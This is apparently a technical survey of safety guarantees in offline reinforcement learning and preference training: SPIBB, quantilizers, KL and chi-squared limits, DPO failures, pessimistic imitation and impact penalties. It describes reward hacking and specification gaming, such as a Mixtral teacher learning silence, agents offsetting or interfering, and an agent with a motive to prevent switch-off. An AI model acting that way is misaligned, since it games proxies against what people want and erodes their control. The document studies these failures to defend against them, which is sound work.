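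Suppose doctors treat a condition with drug A 70% of the time, drug B 20% and drug C 10%, and there are too few records of drug C. SPIBB's new policy still prescribes C to 10% of patients and gives the other 90% whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. A variant treats the 10% as an upper limit, so it can drop C altogether. This matters if prescribing C was an occasional mistake, which the original version would preserve because it is rare.

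SPIBB also requires the behaviour policy's probabilities. These are easy to get if earlier software produced the records. If the records came from doctors, someone has to estimate the probabilities from those same records, and the estimates are least reliable in situations that rarely occur.

Nadjahi and colleagues object that SPIBB is all-or-nothing, since one missing record can decide whether the system may change an action's probability freely or not at all. Their alternative, Soft-SPIBB, gives each situation a budget ε for departures from the baseline:

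Σ_a e_Q(s, a) |π(a|s) − π_D(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Here e_Q(s, a) bounds the error in the action's estimated value, as a fraction of V_max, and shrinks as records accumulate. Moving probability between actions with many records therefore uses little of the budget.

They prove that if the new policy's choices also look at least as good as the baseline's in every situation, according to the estimated model, then with probability at least 1 − δ

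V_π(s) ≥ V_π_D(s) − εV_max/(1 − γ),

where V_π(s) is the value of following π from situation s. This holds for every starting situation, so it is stronger than a guarantee about the overall average. The margin comes from adding up errors over time. In any one decision, the budget limits the error in the estimated benefit of departing from the baseline to εV_max. The discounted sum of these errors is at most εV_max(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals εV_max/(1 − γ).

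With γ = 0.95, the margin is 20εV_max, so ε = 0.1 allows a loss of 2V_max. Values in this setting range from −V_max to V_max, so a loss that large is the difference between the best and worst conceivable policies, and the guarantee rules out nothing. Limiting the loss to 5% of V_max requires ε = 0.0025.

This leaves very little room for change. Their formula for the error is

e_Q(s, a) = √( (2/N) log( 2|S||A| / δ ) ).

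With ten situations, four actions and δ = 5%, about 1,480 records of an action in one situation give an error of 0.1. If two actions each have that many records, a budget of 0.0025 lets the system move only 1.25 percentage points of probability from one to the other. Replacing one action entirely with the other would take about 9.4 million records of each.

These formulas cover the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller. Nadjahi and colleagues report that Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB in their tests, on average performance and safety. But if a developer chooses a larger ε because it performs well in tests, the evidence for safety comes from those tests, since the theorem no longer rules out any outcome.

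The theorem also covers only one round of improvement. If the system repeatedly re-estimates values and updates its policy, a weaker theorem applies. It credits the policy with its estimated improvement, but then subtracts an allowance for errors in how often the model visits each situation, and a further

(1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)²(1 − κγ)) × εV_max.

The constant κ limits how much the uncertainty can grow from one step to the next. It is at least 1, because the situation and action with the least uncertainty can't lead to anything more certain. In the most favourable case, κ = 1, and with γ = 0.95, the multiplier is 15,600. Even ε = 0.0025 then subtracts 39V_max, far more than any estimated improvement could offset.

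### Penalizing uncertainty or distance

Soft-SPIBB multiplies a policy's distance from the baseline by the uncertainty about its actions. Other methods penalize only distance or only uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues show that the distance penalty is a crude special case of the uncertainty penalty, with the uncertainty about every action set to its largest possible value. An action with a thousand good records then incurs the same penalty as one that nobody has tried.

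With γ = 0.95, just 5% of the full distance penalty is enough to make the system imitate the recorded behaviour exactly. Imitation does badly if the records mix a few expert decisions with many random ones, because it copies the mixture. A method that penalizes uncertainty can still find the expert's policy, since adding random decisions doesn't remove the information about the expert's. However, in 2020 Buckman and colleagues knew of no way to compute a useful uncertainty bound for a neural network, so distance penalties were the only option with theoretical support in that setting.

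Their theorem for the uncertainty penalty, at full strength, implies that the learned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2u(π)

for any policy π, where u(π) is a high-probability limit on the error in π's estimated value. If π is the behaviour policy, this is a relative guarantee with a margin of twice the uncertainty about the behaviour policy's value. In the example with two decisions, the baseline's value could be anywhere from −10 to 10, so the margin would be 20 points. The worst-case lead had no such margin, because the shared uncertainty cancelled.

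### Choosing the comparison policy

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* turns the worst-case lead into an algorithm for neural networks, called ATAC. It trains a policy against a critic, which is a function f(s, a) that estimates the value of each action. For each policy π, the algorithm looks for the critic that minimizes

average over the records of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] + β × (Bellman error of f),

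where a is the recorded action and f(s, π) is the average value that f gives to π's choices in situation s. The term in brackets estimates π's lead over recorded behaviour. The Bellman error measures how badly f violates a basic consistency rule, that an action's value should equal its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The critic therefore represents an unfavourable account of π that still roughly fits the data, and β controls how closely it has to fit.

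If π copies the behaviour policy, the bracket averages to zero for any f, so with unlimited data the guarantee holds for any β. At β = 0 the critic need not depend on the recorded rewards, and the algorithm learns to imitate the behaviour policy.

With N records, the guarantee's margin includes one term proportional to 1/√N and another proportional to β/N. In the theory, β grows like N^(2/3) so that the learned policy can compete with better policies that the data cover. The margin then shrinks like 1/N^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. The guarantee also has a term for imperfect optimization, which more data doesn't remove.

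The proof requires the behaviour policy to be among the policies the algorithm can represent. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* suggests that ATAC failed to improve on the recorded behaviour in datasets of human demonstrations because this requirement wasn't met. People may use information that the records omit, and a policy based only on the records can't reproduce choices that depend on that information.

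The comparison policy doesn't have to be the one that produced the data. Jiang and Xie describe ARMOR, a method by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) that maximizes the worst-case lead over any fixed reference policy. A hospital could use a national guideline, for example, instead of its own doctors' habits. As long as the true model is in the set of plausible models, the learned policy does no worse than the guideline, even if the records contain no examples of the guideline's treatments. But then there may be no policy that beats the guideline under every plausible model, in which case the system returns the guideline. The theory guarantees that the system also competes with better policies in the data only if the data cover the reference.

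Suppose the records show that the value of treatment A is between 4 and 6, and that the value of treatment B, which the guideline recommends, is between 3 and 7. Maximizing worst-case value selects A. Maximizing the worst-case lead over the guideline selects B, because A could be 3 points worse than B. Minimizing worst-case regret selects a coin toss, as in Jiang and Xie's earlier example, because either treatment alone could be 3 points worse than the other.

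### Whether the baseline and the reward are any good

None of these theorems provides evidence that the behaviour policy is acceptable. Averaging the rewards recorded for patients gives an estimate of that policy's value. If the average is 0.62, a relative guarantee with a margin of 0.05 implies that the learned policy's value is about 0.57 or more. Deciding whether 0.57 is good enough requires a standard from outside the records.

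*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* assumes that, in risky settings, only policies that meet certain performance or safety requirements can collect data. This is plausible for a hospital with trained staff and regular inspections, but much less so when the data come from an organisation whose actions had not yet been checked.

The theorems also assume that the recorded reward accurately measures what matters. Nadjahi and colleagues allow noisy rewards, but assume that they average out to the true reward. If the records contain a proxy instead, the guarantee applies to the proxy. For example, the text generator that ends up always giving its third answer satisfies a relative guarantee on the proxy with a margin of zero, even though its true acceptability has fallen.

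Collecting more data can make this worse, because e_Q(s, a) shrinks and the same Soft-SPIBB budget then allows larger moves towards whatever the recorded reward favours. A penalty for uncertainty also shrinks as data accumulates, but a penalty for distance from the behaviour policy remains. This lasting penalty is a drawback if the recorded reward is correct, but if the reward is wrong, it still limits how far the system can move towards what that reward favours.

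## Theorems anchored to a reference distribution

Keeping a system close to a trusted reference distribution can limit the damage from a wrong reward, but how much it helps depends on how the designer measures closeness. One option is to cap how many times more likely any action can be than under the reference, which bounds the expected harm. The KL penalty commonly used for chatbots limits an average over actions instead, so the system can stay within the limit while taking a rare, harmful action thousands of times more often than the reference does.

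### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market. If the agent maximizes expected profit, it may cause a crash, because its utility function doesn't penalize one. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, such as how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by estimated utility U and samples from the top fraction q of D. If D is spread evenly over 1,000 trading plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100. With q = 1 it samples from all of D, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-ranked action that has nonzero probability under D.

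Sampling this way makes an action at most 1/q times likelier than it was under D:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that U leaves out, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q.

So with q = 0.1, the average hidden harm is at most ten times what D would cause, however poorly U measures it. The proof requires c to be non-negative because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

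If the true value of an action is U − c, and D's average hidden harm is at most k, this becomes a relative guarantee:

J(Q) ≥ J(D) + ( E_Q[U] − E_D[U] ) − (1/q − 1)k.

The quantilizer samples from the better-scoring part of D, so the bracket is never negative. The margin is therefore at most (1/q − 1)k, or 99k when q = 0.01. If actions drawn from D never cause hidden harm, the quantilizer's actions won't either. But if actions drawn from D cause a catastrophe 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time.

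*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal under these assumptions. Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden harm c is non-negative and that its average under D is at most k. For any strategy S, let 1/q be the largest value of S(a)/D(a). In the worst case, all the hidden harm comes from the action with that largest ratio, and S causes an average harm of k/q. Among strategies whose ratios stay within 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest average U, because it puts as much probability as possible on the best-scoring actions. So some quantilizer always does at least as well as S in the worst case, which makes a quantilizer the pessimistic choice when the reward hypotheses are all the functions U − c that satisfy these conditions.

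The best q maximizes E_Q[U] − k/q. Suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under D. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the best q is √(2k), up to a maximum of 1 once k reaches 0.5. If k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guaranteed value is 0.9, compared with 0.495 for copying D. If k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee drops to 0.8. The more harm the base distribution might do, the more closely the quantilizer should copy it, because a larger k allows more hidden harm in any one action. The theorem takes k as given and does not show how to certify it for a real base distribution.

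Carey also examines what happens when U leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose D takes actions A and B equally often, and their hidden effects are −1,000 and +1,000, which average to zero. A strategy that takes A 60% of the time averages −200, and we can make the loss as large as we like by replacing 1,000 with a larger number. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only copying D has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are at most g per action, the quantilizer keeps a guarantee that is weaker by (1/q − 1)g. If the harms have a limit but the benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either copying D or maximizing U, so a quantilizer in between offers no improvement. These cases matter in practice because, as *When to use quantilization* points out, actions can bring astronomical benefits as well as harms.

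MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that samples from the top 10% in each of six decisions can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it is under the reference distribution D. If the agent instead ranks whole sequences and samples from the top 10%, it makes no sequence more than ten times as likely, but it has to evaluate entire plans.

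### The same divergence with a much weaker limit

Training with a KL penalty maximizes

E_π[r] − β KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

r(a) − β( log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1 ) + λ = 0,

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for π(a) gives

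π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the corresponding normalizing constant. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference as a prior belief that the reward updates. Strong enough evidence can overturn any prior that isn't exactly zero, and a large enough reward can do the same to a low reference probability.

To compare this with a quantilizer, take an event with probability p = 0.0001 under the reference. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise it to at most 1%. The quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so consider any other policy with the same divergence. The cheapest way to raise the event's probability to x is to scale up every action that causes it by one factor and scale down the rest by another. The resulting divergence is

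x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln( (1 − x)/(1 − p) ).

Setting this to 4.6 gives x ≈ 0.57. So a policy can make the event happen about 57% of the time while being no further from the reference, by this measure, than the quantilizer is.

An alternative measure is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π, π₀) = Σ π₀(a) ( π(a)/π₀(a) − 1 )²,

which grows with the square of the ratio instead of its logarithm. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01 it is at most 99. The table shows the highest probability an event can reach under each limit.

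| Probability under the reference | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Chi-squared of 99 | KL of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 32% | 75% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 57% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 25% |

The KL limit is weakest for the rarest events, which may include the worst ones. If an event becomes ten times rarer under the reference distribution, the quantilizer's limit on its probability becomes ten times lower, but the KL divergence needed to raise its probability to x increases by only 2.3·x nats.

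A policy gets near these limits only if the proxy reward strongly favours the event. To reach 57% under a KL penalty, the actions that cause the event need a reward about 9.5β higher than the rest. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the formula for π* also implies that no action's probability grows by more than a factor of exp(R/β). Keeping that factor to 100 or less requires β to be at least R/4.6.

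A KL penalty at least prevents π from taking actions that π₀ never takes, because the divergence would then be infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting total variation, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, would be worse. The optimal policy under that limit increases the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy, even if π₀ would never take them.

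### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy reward U that equals the true value V plus an error X. It shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability that X exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Their proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of an error above t to C/t, for some constant C. This adds at least about C to the average proxy reward, because errors larger than t now occur a fraction C/t of the time. The divergence is roughly

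(C/t) ln( (C/t) / Pr(X > t) ),

where Pr(X > t) is the probability under the reference. For a heavy-tailed error, this approaches zero as t grows.

Suppose Pr(X > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, and let C = 10. With t = 1,000, one answer in 100 exploits an extreme error, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, one answer in 100,000 does so, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. In both cases the average proxy reward rises by about 15. If Pr(X > t) were e^(−t) instead, the divergence under the same construction would be about 10 nats, however large t was.

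Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value is light-tailed, a policy with a very small KL divergence from the reference can't have a much higher true value. So the proxy reward can grow without limit while true value hardly improves. That alone doesn't make the policy worse than the reference, but the same construction applies to harm. If harm under the reference is heavy-tailed, a policy arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence can cause unlimited average harm. The quantilizer's bound still holds, as long as average harm under the base distribution is finite.

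Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. The formula for π* suggests why, since it multiplies probabilities by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). The policy therefore favours high true value as strongly as it would without error.

Independence between error and true value is a strong assumption. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error is also normal, with a variance of 4, but occurs only when true value is between −1 and 1. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value. Yet as we select answers with higher proxy scores, their average true value levels off at about 1, because extreme scores almost always come from large errors on answers whose true value is no higher than 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that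 this kind of dependence explains why researchers have measured overoptimization in language models even though reward models appear light-tailed.

They tested this with two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, but the distribution of its scores for random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Since they couldn't search every string, the search doesn't rule out more extreme errors.

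The proposed remedy is a bounded or light-tailed reward, but this can introduce errors when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, if a trading agent's penalty for losses is capped, it has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one once both reach the cap.

A chi-squared limit also helps if the error has a finite variance, because

|E_π[X] − E_π₀[X]| ≤ √( χ²(π, π₀) × Var(X) ),

where Var(X) is the variance under the reference. In the 1/t³ example the variance is 0.75, so raising the average error by 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. If the tail is heavy enough for the variance to be infinite, this bound gives no protection.

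### When a small divergence is too little pessimism

A KL penalty can also fail when every reward is between 0 and 1, if the data didn't come from the reference. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for π*, treating β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) as the reward for answer a, and adjusts π until these rewards fit the comparisons.

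In their illustration, the reference gives three answers equal probability. The data contain many comparisons involving the best answer, A, but few involving a bad answer, C. If A's true reward is 1 higher than C's, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer C 27% of the time. If the data contain only one comparison between A and C, and C happens to win it, DPO fits that result by raising C's probability relative to A's.

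A larger dataset doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose that a dataset has N comparisons and that, on average, one of them involves C. The probability that exactly one does is at least 1/e, and C wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), so both happen with probability at least about 10%. Rashidinejad and Tian's Proposition 1 shows that, with at least this 10% probability, DPO and two of its variants end up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, for any β and any N of at least 2.

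The policies in their example can't move far from the reference, because the scores that determine the policies' probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. If the reference is uniform, no policy is more than about 0.12 nats from it. The divergence stays small because C is a common answer under the reference. But the reference's probabilities don't show how much evidence there is about C, and DPO has no other source of caution.

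One proposed remedy, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The reward for an answer becomes β(z + log z), plus a constant, where z = π(a)/π₀(a). For an answer to become 100 times likelier than under the reference, its reward must be about 104β higher than that of an answer whose probability stays the same, compared with 4.6β under KL alone. When the reference generated the data, χPO provably competes with any policy the data cover well. Rashidinejad and Tian show that, without that assumption, it suffers the same failure as DPO for β up to ⅓.

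They also show that training can produce a policy worse than a good reference. In Proposition 2, the reference is already the best available policy, but the data rarely include its best answer. If that answer loses a comparison by chance, training makes the policy less likely to give it. With a probability of at least about 10%, the trained policy is more than 0.1 worse than the reference, even for methods that penalize divergence from it. These methods therefore don't guarantee a policy at least as good as the model they started from.

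Rashidinejad and Tian propose a separate remedy for each problem. Their method POWER maximizes a worst-case reward, with a weighted entropy term that encourages varied answers, and competes with the best policy that the data cover. To protect a good reference policy, they gradually change the recorded preferences during training to reduce the effect of untrustworthy comparisons.

Barla and colleagues provide a guarantee that doesn't require knowing what distribution produced the data. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a model on each with a more cautious version of DPO. The combined policy is

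π(a) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(a) exp(−ζ_ℓ),

where ζ_ℓ adjusts for how model ℓ scores the answers to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. This gives the models a common zero point, the average answer in the data, which solves the problem of arbitrary constants in reward ensembles.

Suppose two models give three answers probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Ignoring the adjustment, PEPO takes the minimum for each answer (0.2, 0.3 and 0.1) and rescales these to ⅓, ½ and ⅙. The second answer, which is reasonably likely under both models, becomes the most likely one, even though neither model gave it the highest probability. Drawing an answer takes more attempts when the models disagree more.

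The theorem shows that the amount of data PEPO needs depends only on how well the data cover the policy it is compared against, although the proof treats every prompt and answer as a separate entry in a finite table. The ensemble also can't detect a mistake that all its models share. If the people who compared the answers consistently preferred flattery, every model would learn to prefer it.

### Learned imitations of a trusted policy

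The reference is usually a model trained to predict what a person would do, so it may not be trustworthy even if the person is perfectly trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues show how much can go wrong when the model replaces the person.

Training an imitator ξ on a trusted policy τ makes KL(τ, ξ) small, and training an agent π with a penalty keeps KL(π, ξ) small. Even together, these do not limit KL(π, τ). Suppose the trusted policy would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.0001 because it has too little data to rule the action out. The imitator still predicts the trusted policy very well, with KL(τ, ξ) only about 0.0001 nats. But an agent allowed a KL(π, ξ) of 4.6 nats can take the action 57% of the time, which makes KL(π, τ) infinite.

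Their main theorem shows that an ideal imitator leaves this kind of opening in new situations. The imitator considers every computable account of the person's behaviour and gives each a prior weight that halves with every extra bit in the length of its program. The proof then has three steps:

- For any account of the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the proxy reward. If the event is simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, by Δ bits.
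- Until the event happens, the two accounts make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight. The reward-seeking accounts keep a share of at least 2^(−Δ).
- Once the event happens, the agent can follow the reward-seeking policy at a total cost of at most Δ ln 2 nats.

If Δ were 20 bits, for example, the upper bound would be 13.9 nats, whether the agent kept acting for an hour or a year. More training data helps only by making the simplest event that is still unprecedented more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

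No real system is an ideal imitator of this kind, so they also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student, and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. With a divergence budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent replies, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. A separate language model judged the untrained teacher better in 88.7% of comparisons.

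With 10 nats, the agent used the same strategy only part of the time. Since e^10 is about 22,000, Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers' conversations would look like this. The result supports their claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour using few nats. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward.

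Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible accounts of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. In the example with two models, the probabilities would again be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. PEPO rescales these to add up to 1, but the pessimistic imitator leaves the remaining 40% unassigned, and the system asks a human for help with that probability. If the true account is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would, and therefore

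KL(π, pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π, τ).

Any budget that the agent satisfies relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the trusted person, so the agent can't take any action that the person never would. It can still make the person's rare mistakes much more common, because a budget of 4.6 nats relative to the person allows the same jump from 0.01% to 57%. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator. They suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant account.

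### Replacing the reference during training

Developers sometimes replace the reference with the latest version of the model and continue training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this can make training much faster. They measure coverage by the average number of answers a model has to generate to produce an optimal one.

With a fixed reference, coverage can collapse while reward rises. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, with probability ⅙, a decent answer, worth 0.9, with probability ⅔, and a useless answer, worth 0, with probability ⅙. The average reward is about 0.77. REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, changes each answer's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. This product is 0.039 for the best answer and 0.089 for the decent one. The decent answer's score rises more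 because that answer is more common, and the best answer's probability initially falls even though the average reward rises.

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best answer. To get within ε of the maximum reward, REINFORCE passes through policies that need about exp(constant/√ε) attempts, and the number of training steps grows at least as fast. This happens even with exact gradients, however strong the KL penalty is. The penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty has little effect until coverage has collapsed.

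Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in each round, because each round only has to improve on the last. Huang and colleagues prove that several algorithms with resets reach near-optimal reward, and that the number of samples and steps they need depends on the starting model's coverage. The proofs apply to training a layer of weights on top of fixed features, which is simpler than training a whole language model.

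These results are about maximizing the given reward, and resets weaken the protection against errors in that reward. If each of K rounds finds the exact optimum for the same reward and β, the formula for π* gives

π_K(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp( K r(a)/β ),

which is the same policy that a single round would produce with a penalty of β/K. So ten rounds with a strong penalty can end up at the same policy as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong.

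Bounds on ratios multiply in a similar way. If each round makes an action at most 1/q times likelier, K rounds can make it 1/q^K times likelier, and the limit on expected harm grows by the same factor. With q = 0.01, two rounds can raise an event's probability from 0.01% to 1% and then to 100%. KL budgets accumulate even less predictably. In the table above, 4.6 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 25%, and a second round needs only 1.4 nats to make it certain. The final policy is then 20.7 nats from the original reference, although neither round used more than 4.6.

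A designer could reset the reference to make training easier and still cap the ratio of each action's probability to its probability under the original model. The quantilizer's bound on harm would then hold however many rounds the training took, but the cap might keep the model from the optimum that the resets were meant to help it reach.

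## Formal analyses of doing nothing as the default

Doing nothing seems to require neither records of past behaviour nor a trustworthy reference distribution. Researchers have defined it in several ways, and its safety depends on the definition. A robot that never moves is unlikely to break anything, but under some definitions doing nothing can be one of the most dangerous things a system does.

### Four meanings of inaction

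Suppose a company has written software that drives a car on the motorway. Four different situations could count as the software doing nothing.

| Meaning of inaction | What happens on the motorway |
|---|---|
| The company never deployed it | A person drives the car, as safely as that person usually drives |
| It does nothing from the start | If the trip starts in a garage, the car stays there. If a person hands over control at 110 km/h, the car leaves the road at the first bend |
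| It does nothing from now on | After an hour of normal driving, the car leaves the road at the next bend |
| It stops midway through a task | The car has begun to change lanes and never straightens its wheels, so it crosses the next lane even on a straight road |

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein used as their baseline the world in which nobody ever switches the agent on. In most later work, the baseline is an agent that is present but takes no action. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that these baselines differ slightly. The difference is large for a self-driving car on a motorway, because if the software is on but does nothing, nobody is driving.

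### Penalizing change relative to a baseline

Inaction appears most often in research on impact penalties, which subtract a cost for changing the world:

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ d(s_t, b_t).

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, and b_t is a baseline state. The function d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The designer can then leave most side effects out of the written reward, as long as the penalty covers them.

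Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three choices of b_t:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step, and then done nothing for that one step.

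They define doing nothing as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

They also propose a way to measure d. Let the reachability of state y from state x be the highest average of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The deviation is then

d(s_t, b_t) = average over all states y of max( reach(b_t, y) − reach(s_t, y), 0 ).

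One penalty is based on how many options the agent has closed off. A simpler penalty is based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, but it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

The starting-state baseline fails when the world changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists, so it incurs a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, a behavior they call interference.

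In a follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues turn this into a formal test. They give the agent a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, which has much the same effect as a penalty for closing off options. To test for interference, they set the reward for the current task to zero and check whether the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, is optimal. If another policy scores higher, the bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere.

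In their smallest example, the world moves from one state to another by default and can't go back, but the agent can prevent the move. The agent gains by preventing it unless the second state is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the first to be the goal of a future task. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is 100.

Capping the bonus removes the incentive. Suppose the agent needs n steps to reach a future goal from its current state, and would need n′ steps from the state it would be in had it done nothing. In a deterministic world, the bonus for that goal becomes γ^max(n, n′), which can't exceed γ^n′. Doing nothing attains this limit for every goal, so no policy earns a larger bonus. The proof holds whether or not doing nothing has good consequences.

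### Undoing the benefit of the task

The inaction baseline passes this test, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another example from the 2018 paper, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline. The agent can take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

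Suppose the penalty is 2 points for each step that the vase is off the belt. An agent that removes the vase and keeps it safe for 15 steps scores 50 − 30 = 20. An agent that puts it back after two steps scores 50 − 4 = 46, and the vase breaks. Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't help. With a penalty of p points per step, putting the vase back scores 50 − 2p and keeping it safe scores 50 − 15p, so putting it back scores higher for any positive p. If p is above 25, the agent scores highest by never removing the vase, and it still breaks.

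The result depends on the deviation measure d. If d counts only lost options and ignores how long it takes to reach a state, the agent incurs no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because it could still break the vase later. If d includes that time, or also counts gained options, the agent can again have an incentive to put the vase back.

Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to how people write rewards. A designer rewards an event that signals success, such as removing the vase, but the purpose of the task is a consequence of that event, an unbroken vase. Complicated tasks have too many such consequences to reward each one, and the penalty then discourages all the consequences that the reward leaves out.

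The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. The agent incurs any penalty for removing the vase only once, when it collects the reward. After that, doing nothing means leaving the vase where it is.

### Failing to prevent later damage

Comparing states one step at a time misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact after one step. By the time it hits the ground, the agent can no longer save it, so the vase breaks in the baseline too.

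The usual remedy is to compare a future in which the agent does nothing from the previous step onwards with one in which it takes its chosen action and then does nothing. For the car, this means comparing letting go of the controls now with moving the steering wheel once and then letting go. Lindner and colleagues object that the second future leaves out the later steps that some actions need. An agent that considers jumping, for example, can't include its landing in the comparison. Similarly, the penalty for a safe lane change would include the crash that follows if the car never straightens its wheels.

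The 2020 paper shows that this remedy can still fail. An agent has to go to a shop, so it opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. The agent loses 10 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. When it opens the door, it immediately loses the 10 points, because the vase would break if it did nothing more. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so letting it break adds no further penalty. The agent loses 11 points in total if it closes the door and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the door open. If the baseline is instead having stayed in the house from the start, the agent loses 1 point if it closes the door and 10 if it doesn't, so it closes the door.

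A penalty that could go below zero would give back the 10 points when the agent closes the door. But it would also reward the agent for taking sushi away from a customer, since that preserves options that would otherwise disappear.

Krakovna and colleagues conclude in the 2020 paper that an agent should undo some of its effects and not others. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, so it should undo the effects of opening it. Removing the vase from the conveyor belt keeps it intact, which is the purpose of the task, so the agent should not undo that. They recommend comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and relying on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing the purpose of the task. For example, the agent could receive a reward in every state where the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for removing it from the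 belt.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of completing the task.
- Many tasks have no final state to reward, because the reward accumulates along the way.
- An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

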